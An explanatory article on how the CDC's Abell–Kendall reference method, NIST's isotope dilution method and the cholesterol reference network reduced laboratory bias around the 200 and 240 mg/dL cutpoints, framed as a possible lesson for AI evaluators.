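# The CDC Reference Method and Laboratory Network for Cholesterol: How Laboratory Bias Fell and What It Suggests for AI Evaluators

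## What a cholesterol result must get right

The Cholesterol Reference Method Laboratory Network is a small group of laboratories that check commercial cholesterol tests against one slow chemical procedure, the Abell–Kendall method. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set it up in 1989. By then American doctors had begun to classify patients by cholesterol level, using the same cutoffs for everyone, but laboratories measured cholesterol with many different instruments, and their results did not always agree.

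Cholesterol is a fat-like substance that the body makes and also gets from food. The body uses it to build cell membranes, steroid hormones and bile acids. It travels in the blood inside particles called lipoproteins. Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) carries 60 to 70 percent of it and is the main source of the plaque that builds up on artery walls. High-density lipoprotein (HDL) carries 20 to 30 percent and appears to protect against heart disease. Total cholesterol is the amount in all the particles, measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) of serum, the clear liquid left after blood clots.

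Doctors measure cholesterol because the risk of coronary heart disease climbs as it rises. *Cholesterol Measurement* (1994), a US General Accounting Office (GAO) review for Congress of how well the tests worked, gave figures from some 361,000 men screened for a large trial. Those in the top tenth for cholesterol, at about 263 mg/dL or more, were four times as likely to die of coronary disease as those in the bottom fifth, who were below 182 mg/dL.

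### The cutpoints of 200 and 240

In 1985 the National Institutes of Health began the National Cholesterol Education Program (NCEP), which urged Americans to learn their cholesterol number. Its first panel on adult treatment divided people into three classes in the *Report of the National Cholesterol Education Program Expert Panel* (1988): "desirable" (below 200 mg/dL), borderline high (200 to 239) and high (240 or more). The same limits applied to everyone aged 20 or over, whereas doctors had previously adjusted their limits for age, the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *Cholesterol Treatment Guide Issued* when the panel announced its findings in October 1987.

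A patient's class determined the next step, according to Goodman's *The National Cholesterol Education Program*. People below 200 mg/dL received information about heart disease and a new test within five years. Most people between 200 and 239 received dietary advice and a yearly check. Those at 240 or above had a lipoprotein analysis, which gives the LDL level, as did borderline patients who already had coronary disease or two other major risk factors. Treatment then depended on LDL. Diet came first, and if LDL was still too high after six months of intensive dieting, doctors were to consider drugs, which could continue for the rest of the patient's life. Goodman expected the scheme to bring at least a quarter of American adults, 40 million people or more, into medical treatment.

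Coronary risk rises smoothly with cholesterol, with no biological change at 240 mg/dL. Goodman wrote that the panel had set the two levels "somewhat arbitrarily", based on a very large body of population data. The US Preventive Services Task Force pointed out in its *Final Recommendation Statement* that most coronary events occur in people below 240, since cholesterol is only one of several risk factors. The program's third panel still kept both cutpoints for total cholesterol, as *ATP III At-A-Glance* shows. Because medical care changes abruptly at the cutpoints, an error of a few mg/dL can matter a good deal to a patient close to one. Many Americans were that close in the early 1990s, when the adult average was about 205 mg/dL.

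### Bias and imprecision

Cholesterol results can vary between repeated tests of the same sample, and they can also be consistently too high or too low. GAO illustrated the difference with a sample whose true value is 200 mg/dL. An instrument tests it ten times and gives 220 every time, so its results are consistent but 10 percent too high. This steady error is called bias, which is the average difference between a method's results and the reference value, expressed as a percentage.

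Suppose a second instrument tests the same sample ten times and gives 190, 194, 195, 199, 200, 200, 201, 205, 206 and 210. The average is 200, so there is no bias, but the readings scatter. Laboratories call this scatter imprecision and express it as the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean. Here the standard deviation is 6 mg/dL and the CV is 3 percent. Because 200 is a cutpoint, four of the readings would put the patient's cholesterol in the desirable range and six would put it in the borderline high range.

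Running the sample several times on the second instrument reveals the scatter, and the average of the readings will be close to the true value. Repetition doesn't reveal the first instrument's bias, because the tenth reading matches the first and the average of all ten is still 220. To discover the bias, somebody has to compare the instrument with something outside it.

The bias usually comes from calibration, which CDC's *Total Cholesterol Certification Protocol for Manufacturers* (2004) calls "the key to achieving accuracy." Hospitals and doctors' offices use field methods, the routine commercial tests for patients' samples. Most of these rely on enzymes that react with cholesterol to produce a signal, such as a colour. To convert that signal into mg/dL, the instrument needs a calibrator, a material with an assigned value that sets its scale. If a manufacturer assigns 220 mg/dL to a calibrator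 that really holds 200, every patient's result will be 10 percent too high, and the laboratory can follow its instructions exactly without noticing. A correctly labelled calibrator can also cause bias if processing has made it react differently from fresh serum.

Somebody must therefore establish the calibrator's correct value. This requires a reference method, a carefully specified procedure against which other methods are checked. For cholesterol, it is CDC's version of the Abell–Kendall method, which CDC describes as "manual and tedious" and which few clinical laboratories could run every day. Laboratories can use a routine field method instead, as long as its results are traceable, meaning that a documented chain of comparisons links them to a reference. The patient's result depends on the field method, the field method depends on its calibrator, and the calibrator's value depends on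 a comparison with the reference method. If the chain is broken anywhere, the laboratory reports results on a scale that nobody has checked.

### Total error

A patient normally sees one reading, which contains both kinds of error at once. Total error is the largest deviation to expect in such a single result. If readings follow the usual bell curve, 95 percent of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations of their own average. When bias has already moved that average away from the true value, the far edge of the spread lies at the bias plus 1.96 times the CV:

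total error = bias + 1.96 × CV

NCEP eventually asked laboratories to keep bias and CV to 3 percent each, which gives a total error limit of 3 + 1.96 × 3 = 8.88, or 8.9 percent. The College of American Pathologists (2012), which surveys laboratory performance, rounds the multiplier to 2, which makes the limit 9 percent. ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, does the same in its guidance.

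For the sample at 200 mg/dL, an error of 8.9 percent either way gives a range of 182.2 to 217.8. GAO explained this as the range that should hold 95 of 100 repeated tests. The share is slightly higher for a laboratory at the limit. With a full 3 percent of upward bias, its readings centre on 206, so about one in forty will exceed 217.8 and almost none will fall below 182.2.

The formula lets good precision offset bad calibration. An instrument with a CV of 1 percent could have a bias of 6.9 percent and still stay under the 8.9 percent limit, but it would report a patient's true level of 225 mg/dL as 240. CDC therefore calculates total error for manufacturers but tells them to meet the limits for bias and imprecision separately.

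### Why a shared cutpoint needs a shared scale

A patient whose true cholesterol is 235 mg/dL is borderline high. A laboratory that reads 3 percent too high will report 242, which puts the patient in the high class and leads to a lipoprotein analysis. A laboratory that reads 3 percent too low will report 228, which is still borderline high. Both laboratories are within the program's limit for bias, and neither one's staff could see the error.

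A laboratory's bias in effect moves the cutpoint. A laboratory that reads 3 percent high classifies anyone with a true value of 233 or more as high, while one that reads 3 percent low does so only from 247. The two can disagree about anyone in between. GAO's hypothetical instrument, with its 10 percent bias, would move the cutpoint to 218.

Agreement among laboratories would not solve this. If every laboratory read 3 percent too high, patients would get consistent answers wherever they went, but doctors would be applying a cutpoint of 233 while believing it was 240. The number 240 came from population studies, and CDC notes that the laboratories in those studies had standardized their tests to its own Abell–Kendall method, so the cutpoint is 240 on that scale. CDC's *Certification Protocol for Clinical Laboratories* (2004) even makes serum from a vein the standard material because the population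 studies had used it. A laboratory that wants to apply the cutpoint has to reproduce the measurement behind it, including any quirks of the original method.

### The patient's own variation

Even a perfect laboratory would give the same person different results from week to week, because the person's blood cholesterol itself changes. GAO described a study in which researchers tested 40 men twice, a week apart. One man's cholesterol fell from nearly 300 mg/dL to just over 220, while several others' hardly changed. In another study, which tested 20 people weekly for four weeks, 40 percent moved into or out of a risk class.

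Some causes of the variation within a person are known. Total cholesterol averages about 2.5 percent higher in winter than in summer, and it can be lower in the days after ovulation. It also drops enough after a heart attack that doctors who miss the first 24 hours should wait three months before testing. But Irwig (1991) noted that most of the variation within a person has no known source, and that it is larger than the technical variation and harder to control.

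The usual estimate of biological variation in total cholesterol is an average CV of 6.1 percent, which Smith and colleagues (1993) calculated from 30 studies in *Biological variability in concentrations of serum lipids*. Other ways of pooling the studies gave between 6.0 and 6.4 percent. *Rationale for using data on biological variation* reports a median of 6.1 percent in a 2014 database of such studies. Díaz-Garzón, Fernández-Calle and colleagues (2019), in *Biological variation data for lipid cardiovascular risk assessment biomarkers*, reached a similar figure after grading the quality of each study and discarding the worst. A trial of 9,014 heart patients, all tested by one laboratory, found about 7 percent for a single measurement, as NEJM Clinician reported, which is close to what 6.1 percent biological variation and a little laboratory scatter would produce together.

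Independent sources of scatter combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so a biological CV of 6.1 percent and a laboratory CV of 3 percent give a combined CV of 6.8 percent. The total error is then 3 + 1.96 × 6.8, or about 16 percent. (GAO's summary describes the total as the sum of 8.9 and 6.1, which would be 15, but its detailed calculation uses the squares.) The table applies this calculation to a patient whose true average is 240 mg/dL. The first four ranges are GAO's, and the last follows from the formula.

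| What affects the result | Total error | Range around 240 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory only, with bias and CV of 3% each | 8.9% | 219–261 |
| Biological variation only | 12.0% | 211–269 |
| Both, one specimen | 16.3% | 201–279 |
| Both, average of two specimens | 12.4% | 210–270 |
| Both, average of very many specimens | 3.0% | 233–247 |

No reference method can improve on the second row, since it describes the patient. Even when the laboratory is excellent, a single test is a weak basis for treatment, and Chan (1995), in *Cholesterol Measurement*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on GAO's findings, argued that people should think of their cholesterol as a range. NCEP advised averaging two tests from separate occasions and adding a third if the first two differed by 30 mg/dL or more. The interval between tests matters because a person's level varies by only about 2 to 5 percent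 within a single day in the studies that Díaz-Garzón and colleagues reviewed, so two samples from the same morning would miss much of the variation that averaging is meant to smooth out.

Laboratory bias matters even though 3 percent looks small beside 16. As the last row shows, testing more specimens reduces both the biological variation and the laboratory's scatter, but it leaves the bias unchanged if they all go to the same laboratory. Bias also shifts all of a laboratory's results in the same direction, while the other errors fall on both sides of the true value and largely cancel across a population. A doctor can order another test to reduce scatter, but whoever sets the instrument's scale has to correct bias before the sample arrives.

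By April 1994, CDC had listed 166 systems for measuring total cholesterol, from 45 manufacturers. More than 154,000 medical laboratories had registered with the U.S. federal government, most of them in doctors' offices, and GAO could not find out how many tested cholesterol. How did thousands of laboratories with such varied equipment come to report their results on one scale? Could AI evaluators, the programs, models and people that score an AI system's output, do the same?

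## 1952 to 1986: the Abell–Kendall method becomes the CDC reference method

The cholesterol scale that American laboratories now share began with a 1952 paper, *A simplified method for the estimation of total cholesterol in serum*. Abell, Levy, Brodie and Kendall kept a colour reaction that chemists had used since the 1880s, but they first separated the cholesterol from the rest of the serum. Their procedure became known as the Abell–Kendall method.

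### Faults in the earlier colour tests

Liebermann reported in 1885 that cholesterol turns green-blue in a mixture of sulfuric acid and acetic anhydride, and Burchard used the reaction to measure cholesterol a few years later. More cholesterol gives a deeper colour. The chemist uses a photometer to measure how much light the liquid absorbs, then compares this with the reading from a known amount of pure cholesterol.

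The comparison is fair only if cholesterol from serum produces as much colour as the pure substance, but most of it produces more. About three-quarters of the cholesterol in serum is in the form of esters, in which each molecule carries a fatty acid. Esters produce about 17 percent more colour than free cholesterol, according to Zak's 1980 review, *Cholesterol Methodology for Human Studies*. A test that ignored the difference would therefore read about 13 percent too high (three-quarters of 17), giving about 225 mg/dL when the true value is 200.

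A fixed correction would not have solved this, because the esters produce different amounts of colour. Boerma measured the common ones in water for *Studies in Standardization* (1979), a Rotterdam thesis on cholesterol testing for heart studies. Cholesterol linoleate, the most abundant, gave 30 percent more colour than free cholesterol, while cholesterol oleate gave slightly less. Boerma concluded that the esters explained part of the upward bias, but he could not predict how large the bias would be in mixed samples.

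In the early 1950s some chemists began adding serum directly to the reagent without first extracting the cholesterol. These direct tests were quick and easy to automate, but they also exposed the rest of the serum to the reagent's acid. The acid turns bilirubin, the yellow pigment that builds up in jaundice, into a green pigment that absorbs the same light as the cholesterol colour. By Zak's figure, each milligram of bilirubin counts as about 5 mg of cholesterol, so a badly jaundiced patient with 10 mg/dL of bilirubin would get a result about 50 mg/dL too high.

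Water also caused problems, because it heats up on contact with sulfuric acid. Boerma found that 0.1 ml of water raised the temperature of 5 ml of reagent from 22 to 67 °C within ten seconds, while the same volume of a cholesterol calibrator in acetic acid did not warm it. Heat speeds up the reaction, and the colour fades once it has peaked, so a patient's sample and the calibrator could be at different stages when the analyst read them. Mixing also affected the results. Two Dutch laboratories tested the same patients' serum with the same reagents and calibrators, but their results differed consistently, mainly because one used a mechanical dispenser and the other pipetted by hand.

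Better methods existed before 1952, but they were laborious. Windaus had shown in 1909 that digitonin, a substance from foxgloves, combines with free cholesterol to form a solid that a chemist can wash, dry and weigh. Schoenheimer and Sperry later dissolved the solid and measured it with the colour reaction. Abell and her colleagues used no digitonin. They first split the cholesterol esters, then used a solvent to separate the cholesterol from nearly everything else that could produce a colour.

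### What each step does

The analyst first treats the serum with potassium hydroxide dissolved in alcohol. This reaction, called saponification, splits each ester into free cholesterol and a soap, the potassium salt of the fatty acid. All the cholesterol is then in the same form as the calibrator, which removes the error the esters would cause.

The analyst then extracts the cholesterol by shaking the mixture with petroleum ether, a light solvent that forms a separate layer above the watery alkali. Free cholesterol dissolves in the solvent, while the soaps, the proteins and most of the pigments stay below. This separation seems to matter more for accuracy than the choice of colour reaction. Herrmann (1957), in *Determination of Serum and Tissue Cholesterol*, got falsely high values when he applied a different reagent, ferric chloride, directly to serum. Using Abell's extraction first, with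 minor changes, removed the error.

The analyst then evaporates a measured portion of the solvent layer, leaving a dry residue of cholesterol. Without water from the serum, the reagent no longer heats up suddenly, so the sample and calibrator can react at the same temperature.

Finally the analyst adds the Liebermann–Burchard reagent, a mixture of acetic anhydride, water-free acetic acid and concentrated sulfuric acid, which reacts with cholesterol to produce a colour. The analyst measures the absorption at 620 nanometres (nm), the wavelength at which the coloured product absorbs light most strongly, and converts it to mg/dL using the readings from pure cholesterol. Work at the US National Bureau of Standards in the 1970s suggested that the colour comes from a single altered molecule with a positive charge and five double bonds, rather than from pairs of cholesterol molecules joining together,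 as chemists had thought.

*Review of methods for the determination of cellular cholesterol content* (Zhou, Zong and Xu, 2025) gives the wavelength as 410 nm, which is almost certainly a mistake. CDC's 2008 description of its own procedure, *Lipid Standardization Program*, specifies 620 nm. Boerma did find a peak at 410 nm, but it belongs to a yellow product that builds up as the green colour fades, so an analyst reading the tube at that wavelength would be measuring the wrong substance.

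### CDC's version

CDC replaced the petroleum ether with hexane and kept the rest of the chemical steps the same. Zhou and colleagues give safety as the reason. Hexane should also make the procedure easier for other laboratories to copy, because its composition is more definite than that of petroleum ether, a mixture of light hydrocarbons.

Much of CDC's effort goes into calibration and repeated measurement. It calibrates the method with pure cholesterol from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, formerly the Bureau of Standards). To assign a value to a pool of serum, its staff test four samples from the pool in each of 12 runs, for a total of 48 measurements. CDC reports a CV of 1 percent or less. If the CV between runs is 1 percent, averaging 12 runs reduces the uncertainty from scatter to about 0.3 percent (1 divided by the square root of 12).

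All the runs can still share a bias, and CDC found one in the 1970s. Comparisons with other methods, including mass spectrometry, suggested that Abell–Kendall results were about 1 percent too low, and CDC corrected this by improving the extraction. Boerma thought it remarkable that the error was found only after some 20 years of experience with the method. He also doubted that the correction, "introduced with little publicity", was of any benefit. His doubt was reasonable, because the small gain in accuracy also shifted results slightly from the scale that earlier studies had used. Later comparisons put the method about 1.6 percent above mass spectrometry. *Factors influencing the accuracy of the national reference system total cholesterol reference method* (1991) reported that most of this difference came from small amounts of related sterols, which also pass through the extraction and produce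 colour.

### Why hospitals used other methods

A hospital laboratory needs many results a day, but the Abell–Kendall method requires a skilled person to carry each sample through saponification, extraction, evaporation and colour development. Boerma called preparing the reagent "a hazardous job" because the reagent is dangerously corrosive and gives off acid vapour that requires a fume hood. The automatic analysers of the time could not do this work. According to Zak, they could handle reagents in one or two parts at best, so they could not shake a sample with solvent and draw off a layer.

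Hospitals therefore turned first to direct colour tests and then to enzymes. *Cholesterol Procedure*, a laboratory's working instructions, dates the first fully enzymatic method to 1974. One enzyme splits the esters, a second oxidizes the free cholesterol and releases hydrogen peroxide, and a further reaction measures the peroxide, usually by producing a colour. All three reactions can take place in one tube, under mild conditions and with very little serum.

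The new enzymatic tests were more convenient, but Boerma found that results differed between laboratories as much with them as with the other procedures. He blamed careless choice of calibrators for some of the bias.

### Heart studies and a common scale

Heart disease researchers noticed the problem before most hospitals did. A hospital doctor could weigh a doubtful cholesterol result against the patient's other findings and order more tests, but an epidemiologist comparing two cities had only the cholesterol results. By the early 1970s, European laboratories were using 28 different cholesterol methods.

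Boerma gave an example from Keys and colleagues, who compared middle-aged men in Minnesota and Chicago. Cholesterol was above 260 mg/dL in 20 percent of the Minnesota men and 47 percent of the Chicago men. Keys's group described the two methods as essentially identical and saw no reason to blame them for the difference. Boerma objected that nobody had tested the methods side by side, so it was safer to suspect that they differed until someone had ruled it out. The Chicago men may well have had higher cholesterol, but nobody could tell from the published figures how much higher.

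American researchers had begun sending one another serum samples to check whether their cholesterol measurements agreed. *The clinical impact of assay standardization and traceability* (Morris, 2015) reports that the wide range of results worried attendees at a 1957 conference on long-term heart studies. CDC started an experimental cholesterol program the same year. The first cooperative program aimed to measure how much laboratories varied, prepare highly purified cholesterol as a standard, and test whether freeze-dried human serum could be used as a shared test material. Its organizers chose Abell–Kendall as the reference after comparing how reproducible the methods were.

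The National Heart Institute paid for much of the country's heart research. Morris reports that it began to collaborate with CDC in 1961, after concluding that questionable cholesterol measurements lay behind many failed heart studies. They may have started slightly earlier, since *The Centers for Disease Control-National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute Lipid Standardization Program* (1989) describes more than 30 years of joint work. The World Health Organization (WHO) soon made CDC its reference centre for blood fats, and by 1965 CDC was serving 65 laboratories in the United States and 18 abroad.

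This became the Lipid Standardization Program, which Boerma described as having three parts. A laboratory first measured serum samples whose values it already knew and corrected its own errors. It then measured samples whose values only CDC knew. Finally, CDC continued to check the laboratory's results and granted a certificate only once the laboratory had performed well for some time. These checks later became quarterly, according to CDC's *Cardiovascular Disease*, which contrasts the program with ordinary proficiency testing. In proficiency testing, an organizer compares a laboratory with others that use the same equipment, so an error common to the whole group can go unnoticed. CDC compared each laboratory's results with values from CDC's reference method.

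CDC also kept pools of frozen serum for long periods. These pools stop the reference values from drifting, according to *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Lipid Standardization in the United States* (Hoerger, Wittenborn and Young, 2011). A trial might measure a volunteer's cholesterol at the start and again years later, perhaps with new staff and instruments, and its researchers had to know that any change came from the volunteer.

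### The Lipid Research Clinics

The Lipid Research Clinics were among the most important users of this scale. The Heart Institute, by then the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, funded these North American centres to study blood fats and test whether lowering cholesterol prevents heart disease. Gerald Cooper, a physician and chemist, led CDC's clinical chemistry work for 20 years. ADLM's *Gerald R. Cooper, PhD* records that he was CDC's principal liaison on laboratory standardization for the institute's trials and sat on the clinics' directors' committee.

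The clinics used a faster version of the Liebermann–Burchard test, standardized so that its results were comparable, rather than running the full Abell–Kendall procedure on every participant's serum. *Enzymatic analysis of total- and HDL-cholesterol* (Bachorik, Virgil and colleagues, 1988) compared this test with two enzymatic methods on 1,812 serum samples from a national survey of Hispanic Americans. The methods ranked people in almost the same order, with correlations above 0.97, but the enzymatic results were 1.4 to 1.8 percent lower. Someone with 242 mg/dL by the clinics' method would have had about 238 by the enzymatic ones, below the 240 cutpoint. A high correlation between two methods therefore does not mean that they can share a cutpoint.

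In 1984 the clinics reported that men who took the cholesterol-lowering drug cholestyramine had fewer heart attacks and coronary deaths than men who took a placebo. Morris calls the trial evidence published that year conclusive and says it led to the National Cholesterol Education Program. The laboratories behind such trials had used CDC's values as their standard, and CDC's *CVD Reference Laboratory* still gives the link between those values and the cutpoints as the reason for tying today's tests to its reference methods.

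That claim is stronger for the large American trials than for heart epidemiology as a whole. Studies that began before 1957 had no CDC program to join when they started, and Boerma found few published papers whose laboratories had taken part in WHO's international version.

Even participating laboratories could disagree considerably, because WHO allowed a laboratory's average to differ from the reference value by up to 5 percent. Boerma calculated how this could affect the results of 6,006 Dutch men and women screened in a heart study. A laboratory reading 4 percent too high would have classed 431 of them as "elevated", while one reading 4 percent too low would have classed only 210 that way, and both laboratories would have been within WHO's limits. The common scale was accurate enough to show that heart disease rises with cholesterol, but much less dependable for deciding which people were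 above a cutoff.

### Could other laboratories reproduce the method?

A reference method would be of limited use if only CDC could get the right answer with it. "Surely not everyone's Abell method is the Abell-method," Boerma wrote. The shaking device, tube size, timing and temperature all affect how much cholesterol passes into the solvent, so two laboratories could follow the same published procedure and still have different biases. Boerma therefore gave little weight to studies that had checked their results only against their own Abell procedure.

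Some laboratories had copied CDC's method closely by then. A WHO reference centre in Prague, set up in 1973, used the same manual procedure as CDC and worked with more than 120 laboratories in 47 countries. Boerma's colleagues in Rotterdam had reproduced CDC's version "without changes" and planned to use it to assign values to serum for Dutch heart studies.

In 1975, the American Association for Clinical Chemistry formed a study group, chaired by Cooper, to build a US reference system for cholesterol. The group selected Abell–Kendall as the reference method. In *Interlaboratory testing of the transferability of a candidate reference method* (1986), Cooper and colleagues then examined whether the method was transferable, meaning that other laboratories could follow the written procedure and obtain the same values as the laboratory that developed it.

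Morris cites the study for a CV of 1.5 percent, which is somewhat more scatter than CDC reports for itself but low for a manual procedure with so many steps. The CV measures only scatter. To reproduce the scale, a laboratory's average also has to agree with CDC's on the same serum, and the network CDC set up three years later made this agreement a condition of membership.

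## 1977 to 1991: a more exact method reads lower, and the CDC method stays the reference

A laboratory that copies CDC's procedure faithfully also copies any error in it. To measure that error, chemists needed a method that worked on a different principle. NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards, developed one in the late 1970s, and comparisons showed that CDC's method read about 1.6 percent higher. CDC kept its method anyway, and American laboratories still standardized their results to it.

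### The levels of the reference system

The National Reference System for Cholesterol (NRS/CHOL) is a hierarchy of methods and materials that links a patient's result to the most exact measurement available. GAO traces the system to work begun in 1977 by the National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards, which coordinates professional, industrial and government bodies. *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Cholesterol Standards Program* (Leech, 2000) dates the system itself to 1985, when the national education program started.

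| Level | Who maintains or uses it | What it gives the levels below |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive method: isotope dilution mass spectrometry | NIST | The accepted true value of a serum, as a check on the reference method |
| Primary material: pure cholesterol (SRM 911) | NIST | A known weight of cholesterol, to calibrate the reference method |
| Reference method: CDC's Abell–Kendall | CDC | Values for serum pools and patients' samples |
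| Secondary materials: serum with assigned values | NIST and CDC | A target for manufacturers when they set their calibrators |
| Field methods | Manufacturers and clinical laboratories | Patients' results |
| Patients' results | Doctors | A risk class, according to the cutpoints |

NIST specified how to make pure cholesterol, ordered it from a manufacturer, and issued it in 1967 as Standard Reference Material (SRM) 911, with a purity of 99.4 ± 0.3 percent. *History of NIST's contributions to development of standard reference materials* (Schaffer, Bowers and Melville, 1995) describes this as the start of NIST's work for clinical laboratories. An analyst can weigh out this cholesterol, dissolve it and measure how much colour a known quantity produces.

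A solution of pure cholesterol contains none of the other substances in serum, so it can't show whether they interfere with a method. NIST and CDC therefore assign values to batches of frozen or freeze-dried human serum. A manufacturer can measure one of these batches and adjust its own calibrator until the instrument gives the assigned value. The adjustment works for patients' samples only if the processed serum reacts as fresh serum does.

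Isotope dilution, the definitive method, is at the top of the table, but CDC does not calibrate its reference method, Abell–Kendall, to it. Myers, Kimberly and colleagues (2000) explain in *A Reference Method Laboratory Network for Cholesterol* that CDC calibrates Abell–Kendall with NIST's pure cholesterol and only compares the results with isotope dilution from time to time. The calibration therefore does not remove a difference that arises only in serum. If CDC had calibrated its method to the definitive one, as Leech says it did, the two methods would not have differed.

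### How isotope dilution works

NIST first used isotope dilution to measure calcium in serum. It then developed a cholesterol version for Gerald Cooper's study group, which wanted a more exact method to check its candidate reference method against. *Total serum cholesterol by isotope dilution/mass spectrometry* (White, Welch and colleagues, 1980) described the procedure.

The analyst adds labelled cholesterol to the serum. In each labelled molecule, seven hydrogen atoms are deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Labelled cholesterol reacts almost exactly like ordinary cholesterol, but a mass spectrometer, which sorts molecules by mass, can measure the two separately.

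Suppose that 1 ml of serum contains roughly 2 mg of cholesterol and the analyst wants the exact figure:

1. The analyst adds exactly 2.00 mg of labelled cholesterol and lets it mix with the serum's own.
2. The analyst splits the esters, separates the cholesterol and converts it into a compound that vaporizes easily.
3. A gas chromatograph separates this compound from others in the sample and feeds it into the mass spectrometer.
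4. The spectrometer finds 1.05 times as much ordinary cholesterol as labelled cholesterol.

The serum's own cholesterol follows from the ratio:

cholesterol in serum = ratio × label added = 1.05 × 2.00 mg = 2.10 mg

In 1 ml of serum, that is 210 mg/dL.

If the analyst then spills half the extract, 1.05 mg of ordinary cholesterol and 1.00 mg of label remain, and the ratio is still 1.05. In the Abell–Kendall method, by contrast, any cholesterol that does not reach the solvent lowers the result.

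This protection works only if the label first mixes completely with the cholesterol already in the sample, as Ellerbe, Phinney and colleagues (1999) set out in *Validation of New Instrumentation for Isotope Dilution Mass Spectrometric Determination*. Most serum cholesterol is in esters, but the label is added as free cholesterol. If some esters stayed intact, the cholesterol in them would be lost without a matching loss of label, and the result would be too low.

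The spectrometer also needs calibration, because the ratio of its two signals differs slightly from the ratio of the two weights. White and colleagues measured each sample alongside two mixtures of pure and labelled cholesterol in known proportions. If mixtures with weight ratios of 1.00 and 1.10 give signal ratios of 0.98 and 1.08, a sample with a signal ratio of 1.03 lies halfway between them, so its weight ratio is 1.05. They measured five serum pools four times each over several weeks, and the CV for a single measurement was 0.36 percent.

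Some other substance could still leave the chromatograph with cholesterol and add to one of the signals. NIST checks for this by repeating some measurements at other masses, with a different chromatograph column, or with another way of ionizing the molecules. An impurity would go undetected only if it left every column at the same moment as cholesterol and produced the same ions in the same proportions. Ellerbe and colleagues considered that highly unlikely.

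The method is slow. Under NIST's older protocol, an operator measured every sample twice in succession, took a third reading if the first two differed by more than 0.5 percent, and measured the sample again on another day. GAO noted that the special equipment and costly materials also kept the method out of clinical laboratories.

### An impurity in the standard

The Karolinska Institute in Sweden had also developed an isotope dilution method. When it and the Bureau of Standards measured the same serum pools, their results differed consistently by a few percent, more than the difference later found between isotope dilution and Abell–Kendall. *Comparison of two isotope dilution/mass spectrometric methods*, published in 1982, traced the disagreement to the supposedly pure cholesterol that the Karolinska laboratory used for calibration. It contained lathosterol, a substance the body turns into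 cholesterol.

A mass spectrometer cannot separate lathosterol from cholesterol by mass alone, because the two molecules have the same atoms and differ only in the position of one double bond. Repeating the measurements would not have exposed the impurity either, since every calibration used the same contaminated standard. When the Karolinska laboratory repeated its analyses with the Bureau's SRM cholesterol, the average difference between the two laboratories fell to 0.2 percent.

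That agreement is good evidence that both laboratories handled serum correctly, but weaker evidence that the standard was pure, because they now shared it. If the Bureau's cholesterol had been 1 percent impure without anyone noticing, both laboratories could have been wrong by about the same amount and still agreed. The scale therefore depends on separate tests of purity. For a later batch, SRM 911c, NIST used nuclear magnetic resonance to identify the impurities, and the main one was again a compound closely related to cholesterol.

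A Canadian government laboratory provided another check in 1987. *Isotope dilution/mass spectrometry of serum cholesterol* describes its method, which used carbon-13 as the label because it gave better accuracy and precision than deuterium. Deuterium can make a labelled molecule behave slightly differently from an ordinary one. The laboratory's result for one serum pool was within 0.5 percent of the Bureau's. The two masses NIST measured in 1997 differ by 3.01 units, which is what three carbon-13 atoms would add, so NIST seems to have switched to carbon-13 by then.

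### The 1.6 percent offset

According to Leech, CDC adopted Abell–Kendall as its reference method in 1982 because its values differed only slightly from those of the definitive method. The adoption must have been a formal decision, since CDC had long used the procedure to assign values to serum. By then the definitive method was available for measuring the difference.

*A Comparison of Results for Cholesterol in Human Serum* (1990) tested the two methods on several kinds of sample. They agreed on solutions of pure cholesterol, which made a fault in CDC's calibration unlikely. On serum, CDC's method averaged 1.6 percent higher, whether the serum was fresh, frozen or freeze-dried, so processing could not be the whole explanation either. The paper concluded that something in serum was interfering with CDC's method, though it could not yet identify the substance. (GAO and Myers and colleagues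 round the difference to 1.5 percent.)

A result of 240 mg/dL by CDC's method thus corresponds to about 236 by NIST's, and 200 corresponds to about 197.

In 1991, *Factors influencing the accuracy of the national reference system* traced more than half of the difference between the two methods in a well-studied NIST serum, SRM 909, to related sterols that also produce colour. These are cholesterol's precursors, which the body turns into cholesterol, and plant sterols, which come from food. The whole difference is only about 3 mg/dL at a cholesterol level of 200 mg/dL.

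Oxidized cholesterol, mainly 7-hydroxycholesterol, also reacts with the colour reagent and may have accounted for up to another 20 percent of the difference. Most of it seemed to be in the serum already. If it had formed during saponification, the offset might have varied with how each laboratory carried out that step. Impurities in the cholesterol standard and unsplit esters contributed very little. These shares come from a single prepared serum, and a patient's fresh blood might contain the same substances in other proportions.

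### Whether to change the scale

CDC could have kept the Abell–Kendall procedure and removed the offset by dividing every result by 1.016, at almost no laboratory cost. Isotope dilution was too slow and expensive to replace Abell–Kendall in many laboratories, but that does not explain why the offset stayed.

CDC gives the better reason, which is that the cutpoints came from studies on the old scale. If CDC had divided its results by 1.016 and doctors had gone on using 240, patients just above the cutpoint would have moved to borderline high with no change in their blood. To keep the same people in the same classes, the education program would have had to replace 200 and 240, which it had recently taught the public, with 197 and 236. Researchers who followed cholesterol over many years would also have seen a false drop of 1.6 percent.

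This argument works only if the offset is about the same for every patient. A constant offset does no harm when the cutpoint includes it too, but an offset that differed between patients would put some of them in the wrong class, and no single correction could fix that. The 1991 study found the offset consistent among samples, and CDC's later mass spectrometry procedure again showed an average offset of 1.6 percent. The offset probably varies a little, because people have different amounts of the related sterols. Still, someone with twice the usual amount would read only about 1 percent higher than other patients with the same cholesterol, much less than the 6 percent by which a person's own level varies.

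The history of the cutpoints supports the argument less than CDC's wording suggests. CDC's correction in the 1970s had already shifted the scale by about 1 percent. The cutpoints were also somewhat arbitrary round numbers, and nobody could have shown that a cutpoint of 240 on CDC's scale was medically better than one of 240 on NIST's. But this also means patients had little to gain from a change.

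A more practical objection is that the system now contained two sets of values. In 1987, NIST and CDC issued a frozen serum, SRM 1951, with one cholesterol value from each method. A freeze-dried serum that NIST developed with the College of American Pathologists in 1990 had values from the definitive method. A manufacturer that set its calibrator to a definitive value would read about 1.6 percent below CDC, more than half of the 3 percent allowed for bias, before any other error. Official accounts differ on which value applied. GAO wrote that proficiency testing programs compared laboratories with a target from CDC's method, while Leech wrote that the College's cholesterol tests were anchored to NIST's.

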